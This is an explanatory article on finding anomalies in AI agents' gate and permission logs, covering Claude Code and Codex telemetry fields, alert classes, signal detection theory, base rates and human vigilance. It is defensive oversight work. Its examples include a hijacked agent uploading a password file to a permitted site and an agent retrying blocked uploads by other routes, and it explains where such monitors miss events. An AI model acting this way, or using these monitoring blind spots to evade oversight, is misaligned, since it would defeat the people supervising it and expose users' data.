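# Keeping anomalies visible in the oversight logs of AI agents

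## What an oversight log records and what counts as an anomaly

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test will read files, run commands, edit code and check the results, often without human help between steps. Because these steps have effects outside the conversation, developers put checkpoints between the model and the machine. A *gate* is a checkpoint that allows a proposed action, blocks it, or refers the decision to a person or another program before the action runs. Each decision can leave a record, and an oversight log stores those records. People use the log to find out what the agents did and who or what permitted it.

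A *gate firing* is one occasion on which a gate makes a decision, and also the record of that decision. Most are *expected firings*, which the agent's task, the rules and past behaviour already explain. An *anomaly* is a firing, a pattern of firings or a missing record that these do not explain and that deserves a person's attention. Anomalies are easy to miss because they are few and can look very much like the rest of the log.

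A single agent may have to pass several kinds of gate. OpenAI (2026) described those it uses internally for Codex, its coding agent. A sandbox limits which folders Codex can write to and whether it can reach the network. An approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones (the published example is pastebin.com, a site for posting text publicly) and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Rules for individual commands let Codex view a proposed code change without approval, while certain dangerous commands need approval or are blocked.

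### One command, from proposal to record

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to free some disk space, and the model tries to delete a folder with the command `rm -rf build/`. The model can't run the command itself, so it produces a request that contains the command and names a tool, in this case Bash, which runs shell commands. Claude Code holds the request until there is a decision. The decision may come from existing settings (an allow rule, a deny rule or the session's permission mode) or from a hook, which is a check that the user or the organisation has attached at this point. If neither provides a decision, Claude Code prompts the developer, who can approve the request, approve it and ask not to see the question again, reject it, or close the prompt without answering.

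Claude Code then writes a record called `tool_decision`. If the command is approved, it runs, and a second record, `tool_result`, gives the running time and whether the command succeeded. A refused command leaves no `tool_result`. Claude Code sends the records in batches, every five seconds by default, to a collector the organisation chooses, according to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* (OpenTelemetry is an open standard for exporting such data). All of this is off by default.

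The decision record for the deletion above would look roughly like this. The values are invented, but the field names come from Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Claude Code.

| Field | Example value | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `event.timestamp` | 2026-12-01T10:14:07Z | Time of the decision |
| `user.email` | dev@example.com | The person whose session it is |
| `prompt.id` | a unique code | Common to all events that one user request set off |
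| `tool_name` | Bash | The tool that the model asked for |
| `tool_source` | builtin | Whether the tool belongs to Claude Code or comes from outside |
| `tool_use_id` | a unique code | Links the decision to its later `tool_result` |
| `decision` | accept | Accept or reject |
| `source` | user_temporary | Who or what decided |
| `tool_parameters` | `rm -rf build/` | The command, if detailed logging is on |

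Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, an agent in its desktop app, describes a simpler version of the same event. This version records the tool's name, the decision and the source, but omits `tool_source`, `tool_use_id` and `tool_parameters`. Claude Code has included `tool_source` only since version 2.1.214.

The last row of the table deserves the most care because Claude Code leaves the command out by default. Approving `rm -rf build/` then produces the same record (Bash, accept, and a source) as approving a command that uploads a password file. For servers that organisations add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside services to an agent, even the tool's name is recorded only as `mcp_tool`. The default is understandable because command text can be as sensitive as the session itself, and Anthropic advises logging it only where the collector has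 approval to hold such content. But without the commands, a reviewer can notice little beyond odd counts and odd hours.

### Who or what decided

The `source` field can take six values.

| `source` | What happened | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | Settings decided and no person saw a prompt | accept or reject |
| `hook` | An attached check returned the decision | accept or reject |
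| `user_permanent` | A person chose "yes, and don't ask again" | accept |
| `user_temporary` | A person said yes once, or granted file access for the rest of the session | accept |
| `user_abort` | A person closed the prompt without answering | reject |
| `user_reject` | A person said no | reject |

An `accept` from `config` shows only that the command matched a rule somebody wrote or agreed to earlier, without seeing this particular command. A `user_reject` means that a person who knew the task looked at the command and did not want it to run, so a reviewer with time to open only one of the two should normally choose the refusal. A refusal does not prove that the command was dangerous, because developers also refuse harmless commands when they would rather do the job another way. A `user_abort` is weaker evidence still, as the person may simply have wanted to type something else.

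The field is less specific than the table suggests. The value `config` covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, command-line flags, the permission mode, a grant from earlier in the session, and tools that Claude Code treats as inherently safe. Anthropic notes that the event does not indicate which of these matched, so a company policy and a permission that a developer granted minutes ago look the same in the log. `config` also covers prompts that failed for technical reasons. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged those failures as `user_reject`, so a team that plots refusals over time may see a drop at the update even though nobody's behaviour changed.

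Human decisions are also hard to count. In an interactive session, "don't ask again" produces one `user_permanent` record, and later commands that match the saved rule appear as `config`. In a non-interactive session, the later matches also appear as `user_permanent`, so a thousand of these records could come from a single choice or from many.

Some records change how many later ones should be read. Claude Code writes a `permission_mode_changed` event when a session changes permission mode, for example from the default to `bypassPermissions`. Approvals that result from the new mode then appear as ordinary `config` decisions. Each approval looks expected on its own, and the event that explains it may be thousands of records earlier.

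OpenAI's Codex has a close equivalent. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists an event called `codex.tool_decision`, which contains the outcome (approved or denied) and whether it came from the configuration or the user. Export is off by default here as well. Those two sources did not cover Codex's auto-review mode, in which a second AI agent approves some requests in the user's place. In March 2026 a Codex developer, gabec-openai (2026), gave those approvals their own value, `automated_reviewer`, in *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*. A reviewing model's approval should be logged separately from a fixed rule's because the model weighs the particular case, and separately from a person's because the model may share blind spots with the agent it reviews. Claude Code's field is less specific, since it records every hook's decision as `hook`, whether the hook is a script, a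 prompt or another agent.

### Four classes of alert, and what becomes of them with agents

Network security teams dealt with crowded logs long before there were AI agents. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's networks and sorts its security alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found that the term "false positive" covers both false alarms, which have no security event behind them, and *benign triggers*, which are alerts that correctly match their rule but have a legitimate explanation. In their example, a rule correctly detects a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation keeps on purpose because an older system depends on it.

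Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, sort alerts into four classes: these two, successful attacks and failed attacks. In the log they studied, about half of all alerts were benign triggers and one in ten thousand was a true attack. The classes also apply fairly well to agents.

| Class | In network security | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | An attacker compromised the system or caused damage | Instructions hidden in a web page lead an agent to upload a password file to a permitted site |
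| Attack attempt | An attacker tried and failed | The agent tries to upload the file to a forbidden site, and the gate blocks it |
| Benign trigger | The alert matched its rule, and a business reason explains the event | A rule flags every database deletion, and the agent deletes a test database because its task requires it |
| False positive (false alarm) | A tool took harmless activity for an attack | A rule looks for the deletion command `DROP TABLE`, and the agent was only searching a manual for that phrase |

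Benign triggers and false alarms both waste a reviewer's time, but they need different fixes. The rule that flagged a manual search as a deletion raised a false alarm and should be rewritten. The rule that flagged the test database deletion worked correctly, and switching it off would also hide the deletion of a customer database that no task had asked for. The test database deletion is benign because of the task, so the reviewer needs to see the user's request next to the record, but a default Claude Code log also omits the text of that request. Yang and colleagues concede that identifying benign triggers depends heavily on knowing the organisation and its alert system, and it is probably no easier for agents.

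The transfer fails in two places. Network classes involve an attacker, but an agent can misread its instructions and delete the wrong folder without anyone intending harm. When an alert flags unusual behaviour by Codex, OpenAI has an AI triage agent examine the logs, and its security team then separates expected behaviour, benign mistakes and activity that warrants escalation. The table above has no row for benign mistakes. When sorting a log, it is more useful to ask whether the task, the rules and past behaviour explain the alert, and to leave intent to the investigation.

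The classes are also limited because they describe only alerts, and the worst case may not raise one. In the first row of the table, the gate let the upload through because the site was on the permitted list, so the log contains a plain `accept` from `config` among thousands of others. This is a *miss*, an event that mattered but that nothing flagged, or that a person let through after it was flagged.

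A gate that blocks a forbidden action has worked as designed, so a single block is usually expected. But suppose an agent tries to send a file to pastebin.com, then to a similar site under another name, then by email, and the gate blocks every attempt. The gate worked each time, but the records together show an agent looking for a way around it, which is an anomaly. A badly written script that retries the same address forty times can also produce forty blocks in a row, but that is only a nuisance. The reviewer can't tell these cases apart by counting blocks, and needs the command text to see whether the attempts vary, as well as the order in which they happened. `prompt.id` groups the events that belong to one request. Anthropic recommends sorting events by time, because the `event.sequence` counter restarts with each new process and can repeat a number within a resumed session.

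A missing record can also be an anomaly. Every accepted command should eventually produce a `tool_result` with the same `tool_use_id`, so an acceptance without a result is worth investigating. The cause may be trivial, such as a killed process, which loses any records still waiting in the batch. If the helper script that supplies the collector's login details fails, the collector receives nothing until the script works again. A project's own settings file can also turn off log export, unless the company's managed settings or the environment in which Claude Code starts fix that option. In Cowork, a company that restricts outgoing traffic and forgets to allow its own collector loses the records without warning. An attacker who suppressed the records would leave much the same gap, so the only defence is to know which records should exist and check for them.

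### Keeping records and showing them

A company can keep a complete log of an agent's actions while its reviewers see almost none of them, because storing a record and showing it to a person are separate steps, usually performed by different software. Anthropic says that Claude Code, for example, emits only the raw stream of events, and that the customer's own security system has to work out what is normal, connect events across sessions, detect anomalies and raise alerts.

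If a display filter hides the wrong records, someone can change it and search the stored log again, but no search can recover command text that the agent never logged. This is a reason to store generously, within privacy limits, and to be selective about what to show.

European law similarly separates storage from human oversight. The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which are classified by their use or by the product they belong to. *Article 12* requires that these systems can automatically record events over their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in operation. *Article 14* requires a design that lets human overseers monitor the system and detect and address "anomalies", a word the article does not define. Overseers must also be able to override the system's output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely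 on it too much. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amendment, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (the Act's Annex III) and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product law (Annex I). Systems already on the market by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it is an agent.

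The three articles don't specify how many records a person must review or how a reviewer should find the right ones. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of system events alone are "conformance-insufficient" where people and AI work together, because many serious failures lie in how people delegate to the system and oversee it. This is an argument about what the law should mean, and no court has tested it. The `source` field gives it some support, because it records that a person clicked yes but not whether they read the command.

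An invented company, the *example fleet*, shows why reviewers need to select which records they read. Its agents produce 100,000 gate firings a day, of which ten are real anomalies. The *base rate*, the share of all events that are real anomalies, is therefore one in 10,000. The reviewers can read 200 records a day, or one in 500. If they picked those records at random, they would find about one anomaly every fifty days, during which about 500 would occur.

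*Aggregation* replaces many similar records with one summary record, so that 40,000 approvals of the same test command become a single line with a count. Whether this hides anomalies depends on how "similar" is defined. If records are grouped only by tool, decision and source, the upload of a password file is counted with the tests and reviewers can't see it. *Suppression* is more drastic, because it uses a rule to hide a whole class of records from reviewers.

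*Sampling* leaves the records as they are and has people review a chosen fraction of them. A small random sample is unlikely to catch a particular anomaly, but it is useful for estimating how common problems are in the unread part of the log.

An *escalation threshold* selects records by risk. A rule or a model gives each firing a risk score, and every event above a set score goes to a person, either before the action runs or afterwards as an alert. In the example fleet, a threshold that lets through 200 events a day fills the reviewers' time exactly. A lower threshold makes the queue grow faster than they can read it, and a higher one may miss some of the ten anomalies. Whether the reviewers can see all ten depends on how well the scores separate the anomalies from the other 99,990 firings.

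## Theory: signal detection when anomalies are rare

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. It began in engineering. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) describes an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. Psychologists applied the same mathematics to people trying to detect faint lights and tones. David Green and John Swets set out the early work in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls the classic text. An oversight log poses the same kind of problem. A detector (a rule, a model or a person) must classify a gate firing as routine or anomalous, often on evidence that fits both.

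### Two overlapping distributions

The theory reduces the evidence about each event to one number, which for a gate firing is its risk score. Anomalies score higher than routine firings on average, but scores vary enough within each group that some routine firings score higher than some anomalies. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. Healthy eyes in the example have pressures between 0 and 40, and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A reading of 45 must therefore come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 30 could come from either kind.

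The *criterion* is the score above which the detector flags an event. Once it is in place, every event has one of four outcomes.

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Hit | Miss |
| Routine event | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Benign triggers count as false alarms here because the theory has only two classes of event and a benign trigger is not worth a person's attention.

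The *hit rate* is the share of anomalies the detector flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of routine events it flags. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. The two can differ greatly, as the example fleet will show.

Sensitivity, or *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two rates into one measure of how well the detector separates the groups:

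d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(1%) is −2.33. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies and flags 1% of routine events has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6. If the scores for anomalies and routine events follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations.

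A d′ of zero means that the scores of anomalies and routine events have the same distribution. This can happen with agent logs that lack the command text, because a detector then has to give an approved upload of a password file the same score as an approved test run.

### Trading misses for false alarms

Lowering the criterion catches more anomalies but also flags more routine events. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. If a radiologist calls for further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, the hit rate might be 80% and the false-alarm rate 20%. Lowering the criterion to 2% might raise the hit rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 50%. d′ barely changes, from 1.68 to 1.64, because the radiologist is readier to order tests but still about equally good at telling women with cancer from women without it.

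A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every criterion. A strict criterion gives a point near the bottom left, where both rates are close to zero, and a lenient one gives a point near the top right. A detector with a higher d′ has a higher curve. Researchers often report the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen routine event. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

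Better evidence, or better use of it, can put a detector on a higher curve, whereas moving the criterion only moves it along the same curve. In one study that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists read 118 mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read them again with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer, calculated from their own ratings of those features. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the hit rate rose from 67% to 80%, so d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.7. For agent logs, the obvious evidence to add is the command text, the user's request and the agent's earlier actions.

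### Why most alarms are false

The reviewer of a flagged event wants to know how likely it is to be a real anomaly. *Precision*, the share of flagged events that are real anomalies, gives the average answer, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. Write p for the base rate. Real anomalies that the detector flags make up p × hit rate of all events, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives:

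precision = (p × hit rate) / (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

With the 90% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate above, the example fleet's detector would catch 9 of the 10 anomalies each day and flag about 1,000 of the other 99,990 firings. Reviewers would get about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. Precision would be 0.9%, or about 111 false alarms for every anomaly caught. At 200 reviews a day, the team would need about five days to read one day's alerts.

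The same detector would look excellent in most published evaluations. With bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 3.6 corresponds to an ROC area of 0.995. The area does not depend on the base rate, so it stays at 0.995 even though more than 99% of the alerts will be false. The percentage of correct decisions is even more misleading, because a detector that never flagged anything in the fleet would be right 99.99% of the time. Swets (1986) recounts in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* that Finley judged tornado forecasts by the percentage correct in 1884, and that within a year Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster with no skill could get a high score whenever one outcome was much more common.

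Neglecting p in such judgments is the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Axelsson applies the same reasoning to intrusion detection systems, which search computer logs for signs of an attack.

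Axelsson imagines a site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily and each affects ten records, so the base rate is one in 50,000, a fifth of the example fleet's rate. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms. Axelsson treats every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day.

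| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Missing 30% of the intrusions lowers precision by only eight percentage points, but raising the false-alarm rate a hundredfold reduces it to almost zero. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He estimates that a system must raise less than one false alarm per 100,000 events. In the published tests he reviewed, several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. At his base rate, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. A few systems came close to the requirement, including the best one in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research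 agency, but he leaves open whether they would do as well in the field.

Some of these inputs are weak. Axelsson calls his base rate subjective. His belief that an officer would stop trusting a system when half its alarms were false came from research on controlling industrial plants, such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection. The arithmetic still holds with other values, however. In the example fleet, raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its value increases precision to 8%. Precision also doesn't account for misses, which is a greater weakness. A detector that flagged only one blatant attack a month and missed all the others would have perfect precision, so a team that judged its detector by precision alone could end up with a very poor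 one.

Recent tests on AI agents show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines detectors of agents that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in a web page, an email or another tool's output. One detector scored finished sessions mainly by the tools the agent had called and features such as session length, and it had an ROC area of 0.879. With hijacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At the example fleet's base rate, the same hit and false-alarm rates would produce about 2,500 false alerts for each true one. The comparison is rough because the study's base rate is per session and the fleet's is per firing.

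Evaluators rarely test under such conditions. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied the share. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, does better by using Bayes' rule to report precision at a stated base rate.

### Fitting the alerts to the reviewers

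The fleet's team can shorten its queue by raising the criterion. To flag 200 events a day, the detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.19%. If d′ stays at 3.6, the hit rate falls to 76%. The team then reads about 192 false alarms and 7 or 8 of the ten anomalies, and precision rises to 3.8%. The detector would need a d′ of about 4.2 to catch 9 anomalies within the same 200 reviews. If the team also wanted half of its alerts to be real, d′ would have to be about 5.

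These figures may overstate how well real detectors perform. Abbasi and colleagues measured an ROC area of 0.879, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 1.7 under the same bell-curve assumption. With such a detector, the fleet's 200 reviews would find about one of the ten anomalies each day and leave the rest unread. That is still about fifty times as many as reading records at random would find.

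The fleet's reviewers can handle only false-alarm rates below about 0.2%, a narrow strip at the left edge of the ROC graph. The area under the curve covers all false-alarm rates, including those that would send reviewers tens of thousands of events a day. If two detectors' curves cross, the one with the smaller area may therefore be better for the fleet. A buyer should ask for the hit rate at a false-alarm rate the team can handle.

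### Setting the criterion from costs

Filling the reviewers' day is a practical rule, but 200 may not be the right number of reviews. To find out, the team has to weigh the time spent reading a routine event against the harm of missing an anomaly.

The comparison uses the *likelihood ratio* of a score: how common the score is among anomalies, divided by how common it is among routine events. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an event with this score is an anomaly are the likelihood ratio times p / (1 − p). If the team does not flag the event, it risks the cost of a miss, and the expected loss is that cost times the probability that the event is an anomaly. If the team flags it, the expected loss is the cost of a false alarm times the probability that the event is routine. Flagging is better when it has the smaller expected loss, which is when:

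likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Swets and colleagues credit the general formula, which also includes the benefits of correct decisions, to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Landy points out that its two factors often favour opposite criteria. Airport baggage hardly ever contains a bomb, which favours a strict criterion for screeners, but missing a bomb would be a disaster, which favours a lenient criterion. Reviewers of agent logs face much the same conflict.

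In the example fleet, the odds against any firing being an anomaly are 9,999 to 1. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the team should flag a firing only when its score is at least 200 times as common among anomalies as among routine firings. With a d′ of 3.6, this threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.053% and a hit rate of 63%. The detector then flags just under 60 firings a day, including about 6 of the 10 anomalies.

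The table repeats the calculation for other costs. All rows assume the same detector and ten anomalies a day.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Events flagged a day | Anomalies caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 8 | 3.8 | 45% |
| 50 | 200 | 60 | 6.3 | 11% |
| about 200 | 50 | 200 | 7.6 | 3.8% |
| 500 | 20 | 430 | 8.3 | 1.9% |
| about 1,500 | 6.6 | 1,009 | 9.0 | 0.9% |

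Using all 200 reviews is therefore the best policy if a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, the team should leave most of its reviewing time for other work. In that case, the original setting of 1,009 alerts is worse than having no detector, because its errors are as bad as 1,050 false alarms a day, compared with 500 for missing all ten anomalies and about 240 for the best criterion. If a miss is 500 times as bad, the best criterion produces more alerts than the team can read, which is a reason to add reviewers or improve the evidence.

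The best available criterion can still have low precision. When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, any event with more than about a 2% chance of being an anomaly is worth reading, and nearly nine in ten flagged events are then routine. Axelsson is concerned with how such a queue affects the person reading it. The formula leaves this effect out because it holds the reviewer's reliability constant however long the queue becomes.

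### When the base rate and the costs are unknown

A team can count the anomalies it finds but not the ones it misses, so its records give only a lower bound on the base rate. The rate can also change within hours, for example when an attacker targets the company or a faulty update reaches every agent. A tenfold error in the base rate of a rare anomaly shifts the required likelihood ratio as much as a tenfold error in how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. A team that is unsure of both can justify almost any threshold. In the table, treating a miss as 500 times worse than a false alarm instead of 50 raises the number of alerts from 60 to 430 a day, and treating it as 5 times worse lowers it to 8.

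The harm from errors is hard to quantify, partly because misses vary in severity. Losing a build folder may waste an hour, while leaking a customer database may end the company. A team can deal with this by setting a separate criterion for each kind of action, with a low one for anything that sends data out. Swets and colleagues note that a ratio is enough when a team can't put a figure on the harm from each kind of error. They also mention the simpler goal of setting the highest tolerable false-alarm rate and catching as much as possible within it. The limit of 200 reviews works this way. It requires no estimate of the harm from a miss, but without one the team can't tell whether it is large enough.

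### When the distributions change

The worked figures assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Swets reports that this assumption is often wrong, and that on one plausible curve d′ falls from about 2.7 to 1.3 as the criterion moves. The error matters for the fleet because the fleet's criterion lies far out in the tail. Suppose the detector still has 90% hits at 1% false alarms, but anomaly scores spread one and a half times as widely as routine ones. Cutting the queue to 200 then leaves a hit rate of 82%, instead of the 76% calculated for equal widths. If anomaly scores spread only two-thirds as widely as routine ones, the hit rate drops to 67%. A team should therefore measure hit rates near the criterion it will use, rather than calculate them from a d′ measured elsewhere.

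The distributions can also change after the team has measured them. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, and every one ranked sessions at about chance level, with ROC areas between 0.47 and 0.52. One type of detector had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark. Even within a benchmark, the ranking of the detectors reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls involved tools from the training data. A language model that was told to check whether each action served the user's goal, but wasn't trained on either benchmark, did much better on the second, with an area of 0.930. At a 2% attack rate, however, about nine in ten of its alerts would have been false.

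A change in the users an agent talks to can also make a detector less accurate. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried to detect customer-service agents that had failed without any error message. A detector based on the text of the conversation had an ROC area of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.547, barely above chance, when another model did. A detector based on the agent's internal activations, the numbers inside the model as it works, stayed at about 0.8. Most companies have no access to these activations, and they can expect their models, tools and users to change every few months.

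### New anomalies, and rare events that are harmless

Calculating the likelihood ratio requires the score distributions for both routine firings and anomalies, and a team usually has good data only for routine firings, which are plentiful. For a familiar kind of anomaly, such as an upload to a forbidden site, the team can collect past cases or stage new ones and see how they score. A new kind of anomaly has no past cases, so its hit rate, d′ and best criterion are unknown. Axelsson (1999) likewise wrote in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that choosing the best threshold for detecting attacks requires the distributions for both undisturbed operation and operation under attack.

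The team can still control the number of false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif built their detector entirely from successful runs and set the criterion so that it would flag 10% of them. This method needs no examples of failure, and a busier operation could choose 0.2% instead. But it controls only the length of the queue, and the number of misses remains unknown. In the DARPA evaluation, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems, but false alarms did not increase, so a team watching only its queue would not have noticed the drop. Axelsson suspected that false alarms did not increase because the ordinary traffic in the test had stayed the same.

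Many detectors do without the missing distribution and flag whatever is unusual. This uses only half of the likelihood ratio, because it measures how rare a record is among routine firings but ignores how common it is among anomalies. Suppose one routine firing in 1,000 happens at three in the morning, and so does one anomaly in 1,000. The hour is rare, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so it gives no reason to flag a record. Flagging it anyway would send reviewers about 100 harmless firings a day in a fleet of this size. Abbasi and colleagues measured how much such oddities affect precision. Their test data included harmless sessions designed to be hard to tell from attacks, and changing only the share of these sessions moved their detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

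Serious events can also look ordinary. Most failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied were omissions, in which the agent stopped early and ended with a polite message. On failures that raised no tool error, their best detector had an ROC area of only 0.624. A hijacked agent's upload to a permitted site can also look ordinary. For such cases, writing a rule about the harm itself, such as sending credentials anywhere, is better than waiting for a statistical anomaly.

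### When events are not independent

The calculations so far treat each alarm separately, but a reviewer can often combine several pieces of evidence. If two pieces are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. An alarm from the fleet's detector has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%), which gives the event a 0.9% chance of being an anomaly. If a second, independent check with the same rates also flags the event, the combined ratio is 8,100 and the chance rises to 45%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related remedy for the base-rate problem, deriving how long a security team should wait after a first alarm before acting. In simulations, a simplified version of the policy did better than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting is riskier when the agent may be sending out data in the meantime.

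Multiplying likelihood ratios fails when the second alarm merely repeats the first. Forty alarms from a broken script that keeps retrying one blocked address are hardly more informative than one, but multiplying their ratios would make the script look like a near-certain attack. Two detectors that rely on the same log field have the same problem, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

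The choice of unit also affects the base rate. Axelsson grouped log records in tens and acknowledged that different attacks and detectors would need different units. Suppose the fleet's 100,000 firings belong to 2,000 sessions and the ten anomalies occur in ten different sessions, so the base rate is one session in 200. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate per session would flag about 29 sessions a day, 9 of which contain anomalies, for a precision of 31%. The agents' behavior is the same as before, and reviewers may not save any time, because 29 sessions of 50 firings contain about 1,450 records.

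In all of these figures, an anomaly counts as caught once the detector flags it. A person still has to recognise it in the queue, and Landy notes that people choose their own criterion poorly when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

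## Experiments: how well people catch rare dangerous items

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why in 1943. In the test he devised, participants watched a single black pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved in short, equal steps but occasionally jumped twice the usual distance, and participants had to respond to each double jump. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* reports that their attention began to fail after 30 minutes. Psychologists call such a decline during a long watch for rare events the *vigilance decrement*.

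A detection rate can fall because d′ drops or because the criterion becomes stricter. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper, points out that researchers who record only the detection rate cannot tell these causes apart.

In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) tested people on a task closer to log review. At a US Air Force laboratory, 24 volunteers watched a scrolling list of network addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. They had to press a key whenever a new entry exactly matched one already on the screen. The researchers varied how often the list updated and how many of the updates contained a match. The table shows the share of matches that the volunteers caught.

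| Updates with a match | Updates a minute | Minutes 1–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 20% | 16 | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 5% | 8 | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 5% | 16 | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |

Detection dropped mainly in the last ten minutes, and Sawyer and colleagues suggest 30-minute shifts. Pace mattered more than rarity. Doubling the update rate lowered average detection from 89% to 66%, while making matches rarer lowered it from 83% to 72%. However, each row comes from only six people. At the slow pace with 5% matches, each person had about four matches to find every ten minutes, so the fall from 96% to 75% means five more misses in the whole group. The researchers did not analyse false alarms because they were so rare, so it is unclear whether d′ or the criterion changed.

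The example fleet's reviewers work much more slowly than this, since reading 200 records in an eight-hour day allows more than two minutes for each. A developer who answers one permission prompt after another is closer to the volunteers' situation.

### Missing targets because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, for reasons that have little to do with fatigue. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for a target object in cluttered images, somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence means the base rate.

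Two years later, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff, tested whether people had really failed to see the targets they missed. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 displays of toys, fruit, clothing and birds for a tool such as a hammer. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The false-alarm rates and d′ below are for the other half, and d′ is calculated here from the group averages.

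| Displays with a tool | Misses, no corrections allowed | Misses after corrections | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

Misses tripled but false alarms fell, so d′ stayed the same and the criterion shifted. The d′ calculation is rough, since a rate of 0.06% represents only about six false alarms. People who could correct their answers fixed most of their misses, so they had often noticed the tool just after pressing the "absent" key. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that many of these errors came from the habit of pressing one key.

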